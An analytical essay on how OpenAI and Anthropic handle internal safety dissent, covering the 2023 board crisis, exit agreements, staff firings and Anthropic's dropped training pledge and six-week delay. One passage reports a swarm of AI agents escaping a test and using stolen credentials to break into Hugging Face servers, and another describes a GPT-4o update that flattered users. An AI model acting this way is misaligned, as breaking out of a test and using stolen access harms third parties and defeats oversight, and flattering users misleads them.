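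Some of a lab's work resembles work on a carrier or a railway. Before a test or a training run, someone has to make sure that filters are on, logging works and the model cannot reach the open internet. These hazards are known, and each check has a right answer. If someone had been required to look at the setting for Anthropic's biological-weapons filters and say it aloud before each batch of contractor chats, they might have caught that 11-month gap early. Software that won't start when the filter is off would be better still, because people can get bored with a spoken check or feel silly doing it. Kazumi Tabata, of Japan's industrial safety association, told The Japan Times that Europe and the United States had put more effort into changing machinery and Japan into operators' accuracy, and that both were necessary.

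SUBSAFE is a closer comparison than the flight deck for decisions about releasing a model. Submarines rarely sink, so the Navy can't learn whether a weld is sound by waiting for accidents. It demands evidence before the submarine sails, from people who do not control the schedule. A lab could likewise choose a few narrow claims, such as that outsiders cannot steal the model or that staff can shut it down, and let a separate office hold a release until the evidence is complete. The lab would have to revise its standards faster than the Navy, which changed its criteria 37 times in the first 11 years, and would know much less about how the system fails when writing them.

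A lab's habits also do not carry over to the organizations that use its product. Dietterich argues that nobody should deploy AI where the organization using it cannot be highly reliable. Police in South Wales used face recognition at 15 public events and got 2,451 false alarms and 234 correct matches. Officers at an event could check each alarm by hand, but an officer wearing a face-recognition body camera could not do so while facing someone who may be armed.

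## How OpenAI and Anthropic treated internal dissent

Outsiders rarely see a warning succeed at an AI lab, whereas everyone on an aircraft carrier's deck can see when a sailor's warning halts flight operations. Outsiders usually hear about a warning at a lab because someone resigned, lost a job or talked to a reporter, and by then it has often failed. Still, several disputes at OpenAI and Anthropic are documented well enough to ask, for each, whether staff noticed a problem, said so, got a hearing and changed the decision.

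### The staff letter of November 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Ilya Sutskever, who had burned an effigy of a deceitful AGI in front of his colleagues, was one of the four directors behind the decision. In a 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever testified that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Much of the evidence came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he thought Altman would find a way to bury the matter if he heard of it.

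Two of OpenAI's most senior people noticed what they saw as a problem and reported it, and the board acted on their report. But if a co-founder felt able to report it only in secret, junior staff probably could not have raised it openly.

The board's decision lasted less than five days. The following Monday, employees published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had promised them jobs, unless the directors resigned and brought back Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. Gizmodo reports that 738 employees signed, as did Sutskever. OpenAI had about 770 employees, so roughly 96% signed. Altman returned that week, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

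No other staff dissent at either company has worked so fast. But the staff were defending a chief executive against the people responsible for overseeing him, so their success is not reassuring evidence of good safety judgment.

Devotion to Altman is only one possible reason for signing the letter. Investors had been preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale was likely to collapse if he stayed away. Some long-serving employees stood to make millions from it. Business Insider later reported, citing unnamed employees, that veteran staff with a lot of equity had drafted the letter and phoned colleagues late at night to ask for their signatures. Some of those colleagues felt they had little choice, and few wanted to work at Microsoft.

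Pressure to sign also grew with the list. Early news reports gave about 500 names, so more than 200 people signed after a clear majority already had. By the end, only about 30 employees had not signed. Meanwhile, many employees posted the same sentence on social media, "OpenAI is nothing without its people", which made silence conspicuous there too. The signatures don't show whether employees signed out of loyalty, financial interest or fear of standing out.

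The signers also had little information to weigh, because the directors had explained almost nothing. Someone who cared a great deal about safety might reasonably have thought it reckless to wreck the company for reasons nobody would state. The letter complained that the directors had told OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. Since that mission is to make sure AGI benefits humanity, the directors could have been right in principle. The signers treated the remark as evidence that the directors were unfit to govern, which suggests that many staff no longer distinguished the mission from the company.

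People still dispute whether safety was at stake in Altman's dismissal. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the firing for OpenAI's new board, which announced in March 2024 that the cause was a loss of trust, not concerns about product safety. Two months later, former director Helen Toner said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes several times. The staff letter supporting Altman is good evidence that employees would unite behind their leader when the company was in danger, but it does not show that they ignored a hazard they knew about.

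### Departures and exit terms

In July 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. Its co-leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". By his account, he spoke up repeatedly and his superiors listened but did not change course.

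OpenAI then dissolved the team. Within weeks, Altman announced a new Safety and Security Committee, which he would lead (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*). He left it that September, when it became an oversight committee of the board. This was an improvement, since a chief executive cannot easily supervise himself, but nobody outside the company knows whether the resignations, public criticism or the company's lawyers prompted it.

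Others followed Leike. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned that April, told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the roughly 30 people working on the long-term dangers of AGI had left. He could not speak for all of them but suspected they shared his view that OpenAI was close to AGI and unprepared for it. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks, and said the communications and lobbying teams increasingly influenced what was considered appropriate to publish. If he was right about why people were leaving, the departures resemble what Yudkowsky called evaporative cooling, in which a group becomes more confident as its doubters leave.

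But some departures were friendlier. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left in October 2024 and complained of growing limits on what he could publish. According to Fortune (2024), he expected to be more persuasive outside the industry because he thought people often dismissed warnings from inside it as hype. He thanked Altman for comments on a draft of his farewell post. His complaint about publishing matches Kokotajlo's, but calling him a silenced dissenter would overstate the case against OpenAI.

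The testimony about who still had power is the hardest to check. OpenAI had moved Aleksander Mądry out of his job leading work on catastrophic risks. An unnamed former senior employee said he had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all" (Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*).

For years, OpenAI's exit terms also kept such complaints out of public view. Departing employees had to sign a promise never to criticize the company or reveal that they had signed it. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, though he estimated that his shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox. Altman apologized and said he had not known about them, but Piper then published company documents with his signature that allowed OpenAI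 to take equity back. Within days OpenAI told former employees that they would keep their equity and released most of them from the promise.

This is the clearest case of OpenAI reversing a policy after an insider objected. Kokotajlo's refusal was probably not enough, since the company gave way only after a reporter had the documents. The episode is also a reason to distrust former employees' earlier silence, since someone who said nothing critical in 2022 may have been loyal or may have been avoiding a financial loss.

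Anthropic had used similar terms. In July 2024 co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on LessWrong that some of the company's severance agreements had included promises not to disparage it, and that people who had signed them were free to say so and to raise safety concerns. He said some of the wording had been unclear, but at least one former employee replied that the terms had been explicit. Unlike OpenAI's terms, Anthropic's are not known to have threatened equity that people had already earned, but Anthropic dropped them only after OpenAI's scandal drew attention to the practice.

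OpenAI has published one unusually full account of overruling its own staff. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and sometimes encouraged harmful ideas. Some expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Leaders released it because the measured results looked good and users in a trial liked it. They withdrew it within days, publicly admitted that releasing it had been the wrong call, and promised that concerns about a model's behaviour could block future launches. The testers had only an impression to set against favourable results, so they needed a manager who would treat an unexplained doubt as a reason to wait, as a carrier crew does.

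### The firings of October 2026

OpenAI's most recent dispute began with an accident that the company revealed in July 2026 (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). A swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information for a task. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

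About a month later, OpenAI fired two of the OpenAI researchers who had worked on that investigation, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, as well as Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team. On October 8, the three published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They and the company agree that OpenAI fired them but disagree on most other points.

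OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three fired employees "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), the company said it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations. It did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation, and said that they "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has not said publicly which policies the three broke, or how.

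The researchers' explanations differ from one another:

- Korbak, who was METR's technical contact, said that OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. His reply was that talking to METR was his job.
- Wang said that OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had received access for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. She then clicked on a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.
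- Balesni had been working with other companies on a joint commitment to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says that he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

All three deny leaking a story about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information.

These accounts are more compatible than they sound. The researchers write that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time" during the investigation, so Korbak could have broken a rule while trying hard to follow it. A company that holds dangerous technology also has to dismiss people who are careless with secrets, and it may have evidence that it cannot publish without revealing more secrets. But OpenAI has described the policies as clear without identifying one, so neither outsiders nor most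 of its own staff can check its account.

That vagueness can do harm even if the firings were justified. Employees who don't know what conduct led to a dismissal will avoid anything resembling it, which in this case includes answering an evaluator's questions. The three say their former colleagues are already afraid to speak, but the three are not neutral witnesses, and nobody has published a survey or count that would confirm their claim. They have asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organizations, which would help whether or not they are right.

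OpenAI had made a similar accusation in April 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. By Aschenbrenner's account, reported in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, he had written a memo warning that OpenAI needed better protection against espionage, especially by the Chinese Communist Party, and shared it with the board after a major security incident. He says that human resources gave him an official warning for this, and that the company questioned him about the superalignment team's "loyalty" before firing him. OpenAI has said that the concerns he raised did not lead to his firing.

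In two and a half years, OpenAI dismissed five safety researchers over their handling of information, which could mean that it uses confidentiality rules to punish dissent. Another possible explanation is that safety researchers rely on outside experts more than most engineers do, so they have more chances to break those rules. To judge between these explanations, we would need to know how OpenAI treats product staff who make comparable mistakes.

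The three researchers wrote that OpenAI's mission "has been central to our lives", and they fit Packer's description of strongly attached members who object for the group's sake. They ended their letter by reminding OpenAI's leaders that the company "is nothing without its people", a line staff had posted three years earlier to bring Altman back. In 2026 the researchers used it just after his company had fired them. Shared language can therefore serve dissent as well as loyalty, though here it gave the dissenters no more power.

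### Anthropic's founders leave OpenAI

Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice-president of research, and several colleagues founded Anthropic after they gave up arguing within OpenAI. Amodei left at the end of 2020, mainly because he doubted the company's commitment to safety. Landymore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats*, adds that Amodei thought the partnership with Microsoft was making OpenAI too commercial.

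In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people in a declining organization can leave ("exit") or try to change it from within ("voice"). He argued that loyalty makes them delay exit and try voice for longer. Anthropic's founders had tried voice before they left OpenAI. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that it is "incredibly unproductive to try and argue with someone else's vision", and that it is better to take some people you trust and pursue your own.

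Amodei believes that leaving in this way can change the company left behind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The timing of the first safety frameworks fits this, since Anthropic published its framework in September 2023 and OpenAI published one that December. However, governments and outside researchers were asking all the labs for such documents that autumn, and Amodei is describing the success of his own strategy.

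The founders' dissent did not visibly stop or slow OpenAI, and their departure created another company at the frontier. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If Anthropic's pressure improved OpenAI's practices but its competition left less time for safety work, the net effect of the dissent is very hard to judge.

### The dropped training pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pledge to stop training that had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead would not help anyone. The company argued that if careful developers paused and others did not, the least careful would set the pace. It replaced the pledge with regular risk reports, a published plan for safety work, and a weaker commitment to consider delays if it was leading the race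 and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

The argument may be correct, but the pledge was supposed to withstand competition, and Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge. A safety rule does little to bind a lab if the lab keeps it only until a rival makes it hard to keep.

No named employee appears to have publicly opposed the change when Anthropic made it. Mrinank Sharma, who led a team researching safeguards, had resigned about two weeks earlier. In his farewell letter he wrote that staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", but he did not mention the policy or any particular decision, so his resignation is weak evidence of a dispute over the change. The lack of public objection is also hard to interpret. Most staff may have found the argument convincing, some may have argued against the change internally and lost, and others may have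 had doubts but said nothing.

Anthropic's anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the policy would not have helped much. It works well for an engineer who finds that her team skipped a required test, but an employee who thinks Anthropic is weakening the policy itself has no breach to report. Under the earlier policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Nothing in that procedure required Anthropic's leaders to hear their staff, whereas Benedict's Rule required an abbot to hear every monk before deciding an important matter.

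Anthropic employees can express dissent informally, including through the company survey and in questions after Amodei's talks, but no transcript of the February discussions is public.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The best-known dissent at Anthropic came on September 8, 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in a seven-post thread on X. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes much of the thread. Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, and that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that improves itself. He said executives chose sensible-sounding phrases for the press but expressed fear in private. He thought Anthropic understood the stakes but was locked in a race because its people believed nobody else would act responsibly. He suggested the remedy might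 include a temporary ban on making models more capable.

Stanciuc (2026) notes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon considered both companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, but did not call it fake. He also thought that private companies should not make such decisions alone.

Coxon mainly witnessed OpenAI, where he spent most of his roughly three years at the two companies, according to Marcus (2026). Marcus's essay, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, is sceptical but defends Coxon against false claims about his career. Coxon had reportedly joined Anthropic only in July. Two months is long enough to hear how colleagues talk about danger but too short to learn how the company handles a serious objection. The published parts of his thread also do not describe him raising a concern with a manager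 and being refused.

The replies from people at Anthropic are more informative about the company. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, publicly replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligent system and was not clearly on track to get one. Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Five days after the resignation, Amodei told CNN he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

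Few companies would tolerate a senior employee saying this about their main product. Hubinger's statement is strong evidence that Anthropic's staff can talk openly about danger, but weaker evidence that they can dissent, because his figure was consistent with the company's ordinary beliefs. Amodei had given his staff a similarly grim estimate in his 2022 memo. Real dissent would mean saying that Anthropic should stop building frontier models. Coxon came close to saying so as he was leaving, and neither Hubinger nor Amodei adopted his suggestion of a ban.

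paddo concluded that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That was a fair description in mid-September, but by the end of November it needed some revision.

### The promise to pace training

Staff raised the idea of slowing down together before Amodei did. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI research. Korbak and colleagues write that 394 of the signers, a third of the total, worked at OpenAI, and they credit Wang with coining the term "pacing".

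Signing a statement takes little courage when one's superiors have also signed it. Amodei signed this one, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. The signers asked something of a government and did not commit any company to anything. But each signer could see how many colleagues shared the worry, a benefit that John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works elsewhere, mentioned when he signed. People who keep a doubt to themselves because they think no one shares it may speak up once they learn that others do.

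Amodei took up the term in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published four days after Coxon's resignation. He linked to the staff statement and wrote that he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face incident had shown what a misaligned swarm might do. He did not mention staff pressure as a reason. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

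On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone the start of pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, because it had decided that its next generation of models required a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He said that no safety incident had prompted the delay. The company also moved more than 100 employees to safety work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

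This six-week delay is the best evidence that either lab changed a decision when doing so meant a real sacrifice. Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a lead of three months, the delay would use up half of it. Anthropic could now check whether its culture interview works by looking at how employees responded to the delay.

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, welcomed Amodei's essay as a step in the right direction. But its response, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

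The delay also differs from the pledge Anthropic dropped nine months earlier, which was a published rule that staff could have cited to say that training must wait. In November the company's leaders decided for themselves that their safeguards fell short, and they could decide the opposite next time. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but that also depends on its leaders' judgment. He hopes to formalize the voluntary steps over time and has asked Congress for rules that would bind every company. Until then, an employee who thinks January is too soon has less to appeal to than she would have had in 2025.

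It is unknown whether internal dissent helped cause the delay. The staff statement supplied the vocabulary, and Coxon's resignation drew a huge audience days before Amodei's first essay. But Amodei had signed the statement himself, and his long essay proposing a three-step plan was probably under way before Coxon resigned. A chief executive may also prefer not to say that pressure influenced a decision. METR's staff inside Anthropic could at least establish whether the new standard was real or whether the model would have been late anyway.

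### Other explanations for the record

The table applies the four questions to the main disputes.

| Dispute | Noticed | Spoke up | Got a hearing | Changed the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: doubts about Altman, 2023 | Yes | In secret | Yes | For less than five days |
| OpenAI: exit terms, 2024 | Yes | On leaving | After press coverage | Yes |
| OpenAI: flattering model, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes, but leaders overruled them | Only after release |
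| OpenAI: work with outside evaluators, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Unknown |
| Anthropic: training pledge, 2026 | Unknown | No public record | Unknown | No |
| Anthropic: Coxon's warning, 2026 | Yes | On leaving | Yes | Not in the way he asked |
| Anthropic: safeguards for the next model, 2026 | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |

Staff at both labs seem better at noticing danger than at changing decisions, but the first column is misleading because a table of dissent leaves out dangers that nobody noticed. No public account of the long gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters, for example, mentions an employee who tried to raise it.

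The table also cannot show how much devotion influenced these events, and equity is the obvious rival explanation. Loyalty to Altman and the coming share sale both gave staff reasons to sign the November 2023 letter, so the letter can't show how much each mattered. The informative cases are those in which conscience and money conflicted. Kokotajlo was ready to give up most of his wealth, and Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that Coxon left two months before he would have owned any shares. Both acted as a person devoted to a standard would, but both were leaving. Nobody knows how many colleagues agreed with them and stayed for the money.

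Amodei reportedly doubts newer employees' motives, although Axios had this from only one unnamed source. The phrase "untrustworthy rats" in Landymore's headline is mockery, not a quotation. If the report is accurate, these doubts could affect how he hears dissent as well as whom he hires. Like the officers in Jung and Choi's study, he might give less weight to warnings from people whose loyalty he doubts, and newcomers are the most likely to see what veterans have stopped noticing.

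Competition alone explains the dropped pledge. A lab full of careerists would have had at least as much reason to drop a promise its rivals had not made. Devotion may still have made the decision easier to accept, because people who believe the world is safer with Anthropic in front can see falling behind as a danger in itself. At OpenAI, unnamed employees told The Washington Post in July 2024 that the company had squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. Their complaint was about schedule pressure and had little to do with shared belief.

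Secrecy accounts for much of what happened to OpenAI's dissenters. Any company with valuable technology restricts what its employees may say, and both labs have good reasons to fear theft. Aschenbrenner himself wanted tighter security. But confidentiality rules also keep staff from learning what other teams know, and they give a company a respectable reason to remove an employee it finds inconvenient.

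Anthropic has also roughly doubled in size since February 2026, so about half its staff have been there less than a year, and most of them never worked under the training pledge. If few people objected when later decisions departed from the pledge, not knowing about it could explain their silence as well as loyalty could.

The public record also over-represents failure, because warnings that a lab acts on usually go unreported. Suppose one lab receives 100 serious warnings in a year and ignores five, while another receives ten and ignores five. If each ignored warning leads an angry employee to leave, reporters would find five angry former employees at each lab, although the first ignored 5% of its warnings and the second ignored half. OpenAI is older and has drawn more investigative reporting, so its longer list of public disputes does not prove that it treats dissent worse than Anthropic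 does.

The good news that the companies report has the opposite bias, since they choose what to announce. Either lab could help correct both biases by publishing how many safety objections its staff raised in a year, how many delayed or changed a release, and how many of the people who raised them were still employed twelve months later. OpenAI came close to this in one case, when it explained the flattering model and disclosed that its leaders had overruled testers' doubts.
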